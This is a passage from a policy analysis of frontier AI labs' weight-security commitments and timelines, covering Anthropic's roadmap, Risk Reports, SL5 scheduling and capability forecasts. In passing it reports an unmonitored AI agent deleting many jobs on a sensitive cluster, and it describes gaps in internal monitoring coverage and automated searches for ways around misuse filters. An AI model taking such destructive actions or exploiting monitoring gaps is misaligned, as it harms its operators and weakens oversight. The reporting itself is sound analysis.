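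On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excludes all "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. In Nevo's example of 50 employees who can read the weights, all 50 would fall outside the standard. RAND's SL3 covers employees with access, so ASL-3 covers less than SL3 on this point. Critics also worried that the exclusion could extend to staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models.

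The two-person approval rule still makes theft harder for an employee with access, and there is no sign that Anthropic removed a control when it changed the text. Anthropic called the revision minor. Outsiders can't tell whether the company was clarifying what it had always meant or lowering the standard to match what it had ready.

### Dated goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the promise to pause if protections weren't ready. It also introduced two regular publications, a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets, "not hard commitments", and says it will openly grade itself against them. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

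Anthropic (2026) logs every change to the roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording, so readers can measure delay against a goal's original date as well as its latest one.

| Goal | First target | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two begun, announced on 2 April |
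| First phase of the isolated-network trial | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype that links a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, according to Anthropic |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July, according to Anthropic |
| Checks that models follow Anthropic's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
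| Automated search for ways around its misuse filters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks by users | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Central records and AI monitoring of internal development | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| General hardening of security | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due |

### The isolated-network trial

Anthropic considered piloting continuous staff vetting for high-risk roles and studying the use of confidential computing throughout a model's development, but chose neither as one of its ambitious projects. Vetting and chip security both have long lead times, so their absence from the public schedule is a concern, though Anthropic may be working on them elsewhere.

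One of the two projects Anthropic chose was to simulate its main work at very small scale under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical controls. The first phase was only an inventory of the parts needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic set this goal on 2 April 2026 with a deadline of 15 May.

On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September, which extended the time allowed for the work from 43 days to 181. It did this so that the staff involved could speed up general hardening, which it thought would do more for safety. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. The delay was a choice about priorities, so it shows little about how long such an inventory takes, but it does show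 that general hardening and preparation for SL5 compete for the same people, even at a developer that takes both seriously.

Anthropic's doubt covers the one to two years after May 2026, a period that ends by May 2028, so it is compatible with the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. If both are right, powerful AI could arrive before the isolated networks are in place.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the first phase. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure lost productivity. It had looked at the systems that would take longest to adapt to a fully disconnected network, made the inventory, and begun using the listed controls. It had not focused on physical security, again because it preferred to spend effort elsewhere.

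The update gives no figures for lost productivity, cost or lead time, although the first phase was supposed to include an analysis of costs and timelines. Such figures would be better evidence than the expert estimates because they would come from a lab that had tried the work.

Anthropic now plans to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", which is easier than isolating training. Its current list of goals includes no dated goal to follow the trial, so outsiders can't tell when the next step is late.

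The other project, which Anthropic now calls inference verification, checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It protects against someone secretly altering or replacing a model, but does little against theft. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one harmless fault.

### General hardening by July 2027

The work that displaced the trial is a list of security improvements across the company, due on 1 July 2027, the latest date on the roadmap. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by then. That goal fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation that security depends on the weakest link. If the list had 40 items, Anthropic could finish 30 and call the goal met with the ten hardest still open.

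In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, because it is building more data centres of its own. Physical security had been the part missing from the isolated-network trial.

The date also looks late by Anthropic's own forecast. In the same roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. If a model crossed that threshold on 1 March 2027 and the hardening finished on time, the model would be exposed for four months.

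Even after finishing this work, Anthropic would fall short of what its 2026 policy recommends for the industry, which is security roughly in line with SL4 for models at this threshold. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. In its company plan, it promises research projects, intensive internal monitoring and better testing, but doesn't name a security level.

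### What the Risk Reports disclose about security

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls on the weights, including the cap on outgoing data, two-person approval, approved software and devices, hardware login keys, and hourly logins for privileged accounts. Anthropic says that defending against states and sophisticated insiders would take more investment than it has made so far.

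Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is, says the report lists the same ten controls, with caveats on six of them redacted. Anthropic may have strengthened all ten since the first report, but readers can't tell from the public lists. The August report also says that no frontier developer can yet stop state attackers who use previously unknown flaws.

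Anthropic expects its models to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and better AI helps attackers improve faster than defenders. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways of copying a model, such as training a rival on its answers. Security upgrades planned around today's attackers could therefore be finished on time and still be inadequate.

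The same report describes failures of protections that Anthropic had thought were working. The most serious involved the misuse filters, the other half of ASL-3. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters were off for contractors' traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. According to rud.is, the setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Anthropic later reviewed stored conversations and found no worrying misuse.

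No weights leaked, but the date Anthropic reported was wrong for part of its traffic for eleven months. Developers should therefore count a protection as delivered only after someone has checked every route to the model.

The August report also indicates that Anthropic's internal monitoring, due in January 2027, was still incomplete. Its automated monitors read all the reasoning from its common AI agent tools but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models used tools. In one incident, an unmonitored agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster, and staff noticed only because the jobs were gone.

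### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have published thresholds but few dates. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In every policy it examined, developers promised to secure the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs security controls that meet OpenAI's "High standard", which includes access limits, layered defences, monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI doesn't map this standard to a RAND security level, so readers can't tell which attackers it should stop. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent as its first High model for biology and said it had activated the matching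 safeguards.

That version of the framework set no security standard for Critical capability, but it committed OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one. Sixteen months later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI also paused some of its work that summer to strengthen its controls. A developer that waits to write a standard until a model nears the threshold has to add the time spent writing it to the lead time of the protection.

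Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale, which makes its promises easier to compare. Since February 2025 it has recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. For weapons, SL2 is weaker than Anthropic's ASL-3, which applies at a similar capability threshold and aims to stop criminal groups. Google's levels are recommendations for the whole field, and the company warns that its own adoption of them may depend on what other developers do.

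Google set one date, saying in May 2024 that it aimed to implement its Frontier Safety Framework by early 2025. In February 2025 it said it had used the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0, but that concerns model testing and is little evidence that its security was ready.

### Meta and xAI

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promises to let only a small group of researchers access a High-risk model and to protect the model against hacking and theft. For a Critical-risk model, Meta would also stop development. It promises protections at the Critical level only as far as they are technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta to decide how much protection is enough.

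In a draft policy published in February 2025, xAI promised a revised version within three months. It published one in August, about three months late. There, the company claimed that its security was already good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but gave readers little they could use to check this.

In the table, a dash means that the framework records no completion.

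| Developer and threshold | Promised protection for weights | Date promised | Date reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: helps people with basic training make weapons | ASL-3 security | September 2023 | May 2025 |
| Anthropic: helps expert teams make novel biological or chemical weapons | At least ASL-3 | February 2026 | ASL-3 already in use |
| Anthropic: automates or greatly speeds up research | Research projects on extreme security, plus internal monitoring | February 2026 | First projects October 2026, monitoring due January 2027 |
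| OpenAI: High | OpenAI's "High standard" | April 2025 | July 2025, for its first High model |
| OpenAI: Critical | A standard still to be written | April 2025 | – |
| Google DeepMind: serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | SL2 | February 2025 | – |
| Google DeepMind: substantially speeds up AI research | SL3 | February 2025 | – |
| Google DeepMind: automates AI research | SL4 | February 2025 | – |
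| Meta: High and Critical | Small access group, protection against theft | February 2025 | – |
| xAI: critical model information | Security against motivated non-state attackers | August 2025 | August 2025, claimed in the same document |

None of these developers promises SL5 at any threshold. Even for automated AI research, the SL5 draft's main case, Google and Anthropic recommend SL4.

### Outside checks

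Almost everything in the table comes from the developers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI welcomed the roadmap and the Risk Reports for adding transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI thought it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't fulfil, but feared that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

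The reports contain damaging admissions, which makes them more credible. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes becoming more positive about Anthropic after reading the August report, on the assumption that the company had not left out the worst. Redactions make that assumption hard to test, though some redactions are reasonable because a public list of weak points would help a thief.

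Independent reviewers can read redacted passages without publishing them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave the reviewers five redacted passages and answered more than two dozen questions. That review covered automated research, not weight security. According to rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The same arrangement could work for the ten controls on the weights.

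Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a highly capable model, defined as one able to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. By the time such a model exists, it would be too late to begin any long-lead item that reviewers found missing. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review earlier.

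Anthropic also holds certificates for its general security practices, but these don't show whether it could stop an attack by a national government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and forbids materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law adds limited pressure, because fines are at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size, and a developer can comply by promising little.

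In September 2026, members of Congress wrote to AI labs with questions about the theft of model weights. A lab doesn't have to answer such a letter, but members can use it to ask for information that the published frameworks leave out, such as the date each protection first covered every copy of the weights, who checked it, and which protections the lab has not yet ordered.

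## Which security work must start first

Anthropic put general hardening ahead of its isolated-network trial in 2026 because both needed the same staff. Any developer preparing for SL5 faces similar choices. The critical path method, a standard way to schedule large projects, identifies the tasks that must start at once if the project is to finish as early as possible. For SL5, these are probably new chips and a secure building. Tasks such as capping outgoing data and deleting spare copies of the weights reduce the risk of theft much sooner, so a developer also needs to start them early.

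### How the critical path method works

Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed the method between December 1956 and February 1959 (Kelley and Walker, *The origins of CPM*). They designed it to coordinate the many kinds of specialist in a large engineering project, from researchers and designers to builders and suppliers (Kelley and Walker 1959, *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*). An SL5 project needs a similar mix of specialists.

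The planner lists every task, how long it takes and which tasks must finish before it can start. The planner then works forwards from the first task to find the earliest date each task can finish, and backwards from the end to find the latest date each can finish without delaying the project. The gap between those two dates is the task's slack. The chain of tasks with no slack is the critical path, and a month's delay to any of them delays the whole project by a month.

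The table applies this to an imaginary lab that wants a secure site for its most capable model. All the durations are illustrative but loosely in line with the evidence on people, buildings and chips. Installation can start only once the building and the chips are ready, and the workloads can move only once the chips are installed and the staff are vetted.

| Task | Months needed | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest finish | Slack |
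|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write requirements | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Set up quick controls | 4 | 2 | 6 | 46 | 40 |
| Design vetting | 3 | 2 | 5 | 33 | 28 |
| Run vetting | 9 | 5 | 14 | 42 | 28 |
| Design building | 6 | 2 | 8 | 17 | 9 |
| Construct building | 18 | 8 | 26 | 35 | 9 |
| Accredit building | 3 | 26 | 29 | 38 | 9 |
| Specify new chips | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Wait for delivery of chips | 30 | 8 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
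| Install chips | 4 | 38 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Move workloads | 4 | 42 | 46 | 46 | 0 |

The chips determine the project's length, which is 46 months (2 + 6 + 30 + 4 + 4). The building is ready nine months before the chips arrive, and vetting finishes 28 months before anyone needs the vetted staff. The quick controls, caps on outgoing data and two-person approval, are working at month 6.

Kelley's later mathematical paper, also titled *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, gives each task a cost as well as a duration, so that a planner can work out where spending more would shorten the project. If the lab paid its builder to finish three months sooner, the project would still take 46 months, but paying the chip maker to deliver three months sooner would cut it to 43.

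### When one team has to do several tasks

The table assumes that separate teams work on the branches at the same time. But few people understand both state espionage and AI systems, and a lab might have only one team able to write the security designs. *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures*, a university textbook chapter, treats assigning people and equipment to tasks as part of scheduling, along with setting dates.

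Suppose one team must specify the chips and design the building, one at a time. If it starts with the chips, the building is ready at month 35, still before the chips arrive, and the project takes 46 months as before. If it starts with the building, the lab orders the chips six months later and the project takes 52 months.

If the same team also has to set up the quick controls, getting them working sooner can delay the whole project. If the team sets them up first, the controls are working at month 6, but the project finishes four months late. If it specifies the chips first and sets up the quick controls next, the controls are working at month 12, but the building design starts late and the project finishes a month behind schedule. If it leaves the quick controls until after the building design, the project stays on schedule, but the controls aren't working until month 18. The best order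 depends on how soon the lab expects to have a model worth stealing. A lab that already has one should probably set up the quick controls first, and a lab that expects to be years away from one can start with the chips.

The critical path alone is a poor guide to priorities. No other task depends on the quick controls, so they have 40 months of slack and could wait until the last four months without delaying the finish. But the lab also wants to reduce the time its models spend poorly protected, and quick controls help most with that when they come first.

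### Replacing new chips with existing ones

If the lab instead buys chips already on the market, they arrive at month 14, 12 months after it writes its requirements. The building isn't ready until month 29, so it now determines how long the project takes. The total is 37 months (2 + 6 + 18 + 3 + 4 + 4), nine fewer than before. Getting the chips even sooner would not shorten the project.

The lab gives up the stronger chip protections that Thiergart and colleagues ask for. An attacker who broke the host processor's protection, or who could open the chips, would therefore have a better chance of reading the weights. The building, the guards and the cap on outgoing data would still be in place.

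The lab could do both by opening the site with existing chips at month 37 and replacing them when the new ones arrive. If the new chips still come at month 38, the upgrade could finish by month 46. The lab would pay for two sets of chips but have a working secure site nine months earlier.

Starting the building as early as possible keeps the faster plan, which uses existing chips, available to the lab. Under the first plan, the lab could begin designing the building at month 11 instead of month 2 without delaying the project. But if a model then approached its threshold sooner than expected and the lab switched to existing chips, the project would still take 46 months because of the late building.

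Smaller sites may avoid much of the wait. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers can already use proven technology to build secure sites for running finished models. It recommends starting detailed design and prototypes. Because these sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergencies and pilot projects, not for general use.

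### How caps on outgoing data work

Under RAND's benchmark for SL4, hardware enforces the cap on outgoing data, for example through cables with limited capacity, so an intruder who controlled every computer inside still couldn't raise it. RAND gives the example of limiting outgoing data across all connections to 5% of the size of the weights per year, but says setting the right figure needs more research.

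For two terabytes of weights, a limit of 5% a year is 100 gigabytes, or about three kilobytes per second. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to copy the whole file. The cap of one megabyte per second used in earlier examples is about 300 times higher and would let a thief copy the file in 23 days.

But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only four bits, which would shrink a two-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes if the original used 16. Many models are also a "mixture of experts", in which different parts handle different inputs, and RAND thinks that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the compressed version would be 125 gigabytes, which would take 15 months to steal under the same cap. RAND therefore advises planners to assume that the weights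 are effectively at most a tenth the size of the file.

Tighter caps restrict legitimate use. At four bytes per token, a cap of three kilobytes per second allows about 800 tokens per second. A million customers who each received 1,000 tokens a day would need more than 14 times that rate, so a lab couldn't run a mass-market service from a site with that cap. This helps explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed so strongly about caps.

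A lab that uses its model mainly for its own research can adapt more easily to a cap on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the protected model could send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models elsewhere on the isolated network would carry out. They haven't yet settled how high the cap should be, and they warn that the approach works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Small but dangerous models would need a different protection, as would research know-how, which someone can reveal in a phone call.

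RAND suggests testing a cap by placing software beside the weights and having it repeatedly try to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. Staff would also search by hand for other ways out.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Each copy of the weights needs its own cap on how much data can leave, and a thief can combine what leaves from different copies. If 20 sites each held the weights and each let out 5% of the file a year, a thief with access to all of them could take a different 5% from each and have the whole file within a year. A thief who found an uncapped copy on a forgotten server could take the whole file from there, whatever the caps on the other copies.

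RAND says many other controls depend on first gathering the weights onto a few monitored systems, so a lab should begin by finding every copy. At SL3, staff can't copy the weights without approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. RAND would allow 20 people to make copies, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output.

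The number of people with access matters partly because their data allowances add up. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out one gigabyte of results a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to remove a 500-gigabyte compressed model, but a hacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months. If there were only ten accounts, the hacker would need more than four years.

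Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the model weights to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Reducing access also takes longer than it looks because, according to RAND, popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings requires full access to the weights. A lab may have to replace its researchers' tools before it can withdraw their access.

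Two-person approval supports both measures, but only if nobody can get around it. RAND gives the example of a command that forces a change through without review. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the software that handles the weights take effect, so an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers couldn't propose, approve and deploy a change overnight.

Four months is probably optimistic for the quick controls. Microsoft needed about ten months to secure its signing keys, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard seven months after publishing a detailed plan. If the quick controls took ten months, they would be working at month 12 and the project would still finish on time, but the weights would be poorly protected for six more months.

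### What published sources treat as urgent

RAND thought most of its eight urgent measures were feasible within about a year. Many of the experts it interviewed also independently stressed confidential computing and modern, well-run security infrastructure as foundations. Without that infrastructure, a security team can't see or control what is happening.

The SL5 draft instead covers slow work, such as chips and buildings. RAND's measures reduce the risk of theft during the years this work takes. Neither list ranks its measures by how much security each adds, so a lab has to judge that itself.

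A lab's first six months could therefore include finding and deleting spare copies, capping the remaining systems, writing the chip specification, designing the building and drafting vetting rules. Vetting has 28 months of slack, but it is worth starting early because the lab also needs trustworthy people to run the quick controls.

### Is partial security worthless against a major state?

Critics can argue that quick controls achieve little against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Some of their evidence comes from RAND, which warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. RAND also judged in 2024 that standard methods couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Such a state may know of dozens of unfixed software flaws. An earlier RAND study found that after a developer of attack tools finds such a flaw,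 the median time until an outsider discovers it is five years. A state with 50 of these flaws could probably defeat intrusion-detection software, and perhaps several layers of defence.

A lab can't rely on one excellent control. A cap on network traffic won't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and a locked room won't protect weights that are also on a laptop. A lab short on time should therefore put a reasonable control on every route to the weights before perfecting any one control.

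Partial security is still useful, because most attacks are weaker than the top-priority operations that SL5 addresses. A leading state can mount far more standard operations than top-priority ones, so protection that stops the standard kind forces the state to use one of its scarcer top-priority operations. That protection also stops criminals and many dishonest employees.

A hardware cap is useful even against stronger attackers because it slows theft whether or not anyone notices the intruder. If copying the weights takes 15 months instead of a few hours, defenders have longer to find the intrusion, and a state attacker may end up with an outdated model. The cap doesn't guarantee that the weights are safe, since the state can still look for another way to get them out.

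The larger danger may be that a lab treats its quick controls as good enough and postpones the rest. It can guard against this by continuing to count a model as exposed until the full security level is in place. If a model crossed its SL5 threshold at month 20 in the worked example, the exposure would be 26 months with new chips or 17 with existing ones, however well the quick controls worked.

### How far AI can shorten the work

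Some developers may hope that AI will do much of this work faster, and there is some evidence that it can. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system that looks for ways around its biological weapons filters. It compared the system's results with entries from outside researchers, whom it had offered rewards for finding such weaknesses between April and September. Across eight test questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human researchers took weeks to months.

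Anthropic judged its own system and has not yet published the details. The test also covered filters that stop misuse, not the software protecting the weights. Still, it suggests that AI could greatly shorten the search for security weaknesses, including the outside testing that RAND considers urgent.

After a weakness is found, someone must write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. RAND's examples suggest that these later steps often take longest. The attackers who breached the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in an employee's home media software that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Microsoft took months to properly fix a flaw in its email servers that attackers were already exploiting on a large scale. AI can help write and test fixes, but the SL5 draft requires every change to software in a weight enclave to pass testing and be signed before it runs. Attackers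 also have AI tools, so faster testing may do little more than help a lab keep up with them.

Suppose AI halves the time for every task in the worked example that is done mainly at a desk: writing requirements, designing the vetting and the building, specifying the chips, setting up the quick controls and moving the workloads. The quick controls would be working at month 3 instead of month 6, and the whole project would take 40 months (1 + 3 + 30 + 4 + 2) instead of 46. Even if these tasks took no time, delivering and installing the chips would still take 34 months.

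AI can do little about most of what remains:

- Builders must still pour concrete and install shielding.
- Chip factories need months to make the first samples and more to increase output.
- Background investigators have to wait for interviews and replies from references.
- Laws and regulations have to go through Congress and federal agencies.

Chip design may be the largest exception. Architecture and detailed design take 24 of the 40 months in the illustrative chip cycle described earlier, and AI might save the chip maker a lot of time on them. If that brought delivery forward by nine months, the project in the worked example would finish at month 37. Delivering the chips even earlier would not bring that date forward unless the building was also ready sooner.

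## When to start if capability forecasts disagree

A lab that needs three or four years to build a secure site has to begin before it knows when a model will cross the threshold. Published forecasts for very capable AI range from early 2027 to about 2050. The lab mainly needs to estimate the chance that a model will cross the threshold before the protection could be finished, and it can do that without deciding which forecast is right.

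### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers face a similar problem. Large quantum computers, which nobody is known to have built yet, would break the public-key encryption that protects much of the world's internet traffic, and replacing that encryption takes years. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must switch to quantum-safe methods before such computers exist, and even earlier if their secrets have to last. His rule, usually called Mosca's inequality, compares three periods:

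- **x:** how long the secrets must stay safe
- **y:** how long the switch takes
- **z:** how long it will be until someone can break the old encryption

An organisation is already too late to protect everything if x + y is greater than z, where x is how long its messages must stay secret, y is how long it needs to switch to quantum-resistant encryption, and z is how long until a quantum computer can break its current encryption. The formula includes x because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years, the switch takes five, and the quantum computer arrives in twelve. The ministry finishes switching seven years before the computer arrives, but 10 + 5 is three more than 12, so a spy will be able to read messages from the last three years of the switch while they are still sensitive.

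Governments and companies have since set deadlines for much the same reasons. The US dates come from the White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), and the British ones from the National Cyber Security Centre's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*. The European Commission has published a roadmap for EU members. SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026) reports Google's target, and the internet company Cloudflare (2026) has announced one too.

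| Who | First milestone | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Quantum-safe key exchange on the most important federal systems by the end of 2030 | Digital signatures on those systems by the end of 2031, other systems by 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Find the affected systems and make a plan by 2028 | Most urgent work by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| European Union | Begin by the end of 2026 | High-risk uses by the end of 2030 |
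| Google | – | Its own migration by 2029 |
| Cloudflare | First quantum-safe authentication by mid-2026 | All products by 2029 |

Target dates for quantum-ready migration have moved because the forecasts moved. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that US agencies were aiming for 2035 under a 2022 memo, and quotes a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy who thinks even 2031 is "too late. Way too late." Cloudflare brought its target forward to 2029 after two research groups announced, on the same day, ways to break common encryption with far fewer resources.

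The nearer date also changed which work Cloudflare prioritized. While quantum computers seemed distant, the main danger was that attackers could record traffic and decrypt it later, so Cloudflare replaced encryption first. If quantum computers are only a few years away, forged logins and software updates become the greater danger, and replacing the systems that prevent forgery involves a long chain of dependent steps.

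The deadlines may be optimistic. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST found past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years to go from a published standard to full use. NIST finished its first quantum-safe standards in August 2024, so at that pace they would be in full use between 2034 and 2044.

### Adapting the inequality to model weights

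For a lab, y is the lead time of a protection, and z is the time until the lab first has weights above the threshold. The x mostly drops out, because stealing a weak model today doesn't give the thief the stronger one the lab trains later. The lab is late if the lead time is longer than the time to the threshold.

The time that data must stay secret, x, still matters in one case, when a lab sends encrypted weights between buildings. A state that recorded those weights in 2028 could decrypt them in the 2030s if it had a quantum computer by then, and even an outdated model might help someone make a weapon. The encryption devices that connect a lab's sites therefore need quantum-safe keys from the first day. The US order may help with supply, since it requires the Commerce Department to change its validation process by December 2026 so that encryption products get certificates faster.

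The lab should also set its deadline for security upgrades at the day the weights first exist, which comes before tests show what the model can do. If the last part of training takes three months and testing takes one, a thief could have the dangerous weights up to four months before the lab knows they are dangerous.

### The timing rule

If work on a protection starts at month s and takes L months, and the threshold arrives at month T, the exposure is s + L − T months, or zero if the work finishes before T. The lab doesn't know T, so it has to average the exposure over the possible dates, weighted by how likely each one is.

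Delaying the start by one month adds a month of exposure if the threshold arrives before the protection is ready, and none otherwise. Each month of delay therefore raises the expected exposure, in months, by the probability that T falls before s + L.

The table shows an illustrative case in which the protection takes 36 months. The last three columns give the exposure in months for each start date.

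| Threshold arrives at month | Chance | Start now | Start in 12 months | Start in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| 24 | 0.3 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 48 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 96 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected exposure | | 8.4 | 14.4 | 24.0 |

The first year of delay adds 6 months of expected exposure (12 × 0.5), because there is a 50% chance that AI capability reaches the threshold before the protection is in place. The second year adds 9.6 months (12 × 0.8), because by then the chance is 80%.

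A planner who used only the average forecast would start too late. The average arrival time is 43.2 months and the protection takes 36, so the lab would wait about seven months, which would raise its expected exposure from 8.4 months to 12.

To decide when to start, the lab also has to put a price on exposure. Suppose starting a month earlier costs $2 million in interest and salaries, and the lab would pay $20 million to avoid a month of exposure. It should then start as soon as the chance of being late exceeds 10%.

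The rule treats every month of exposure as equally bad. If a state could always steal the weights in the first month, only the chance of being exposed at all would matter. In the example, that chance is 50% whether the lab starts now or in exactly a year, and it jumps to 80% if the lab starts soon after that. Most attackers probably need longer than a month, in which case each extra month helps them.

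### What current forecasts imply

Anthropic gives the earliest plausible date for automated research, early 2027. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional American lab automates AI research by about August 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures has been about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 28 months from publication to August 2027 would stretch to 43, ending in November 2028. This is a crude extrapolation, not the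 group's own forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates from its surveys in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median "superforecaster" (a person with a strong forecasting record) expects it in 2047.

The next table uses the same assumptions as the earlier worked example. A lab starting in January 2027 would take 37 months with existing chips, finishing in February 2030, or 46 months with new ones, finishing in November 2030.

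| Forecast | Date | Kind of date | Exposure with existing chips | Exposure with new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2027 (taken as March) | Earliest plausible | 35 months | 44 months |
| OpenAI | March 2028 | Company goal | 23 months | 32 months |
| *AI 2027* at 65% of its pace | November 2028 | Extrapolation | 15 months | 24 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2047 to 2050 | Median, if AGI arrives by 2100 | None | None |

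Even if the SL5 Task Force meets its target, SL5 protection would come after OpenAI's goal date. If the slow parts are ready at the end of 2028 and a lab then takes six months to switch on SL5, the protection works from mid-2029, 15 months after that date. If the slow parts take until the end of 2029, it works from mid-2030.

The forecasts disagree partly because they define the capability differently. The institute's survey asks about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model might be able to automate AI research, and so need SL5, long before it could do every lawyer's and accountant's job. The institute also thinks that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

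A median of 2050 also does not determine the probability of an early arrival, which the timing rule requires. Suppose someone who accepts the fast forecasts gives a 70% chance that a model crosses the threshold before February 2030, while someone who accepts the slow ones gives 5%. A lab that gives the fast view only a 10% chance of being right would still estimate an 11.5% chance of a crossing by then (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05), which is above the 10% at which the lab in the illustration should start. With the illustration's prices, people whose AI forecasts differ by 20 years can still agree that the work should begin.

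### The security forecast in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has a supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), that forecasts how well labs would protect themselves. It extends RAND's levels by scoring the protection of weights separately from the protection of research secrets. In early 2026 the scenario's fictional lab, OpenBrain, is at SL2 and working towards SL3, and is still far from protection against states. Its rivals are three to nine months behind.

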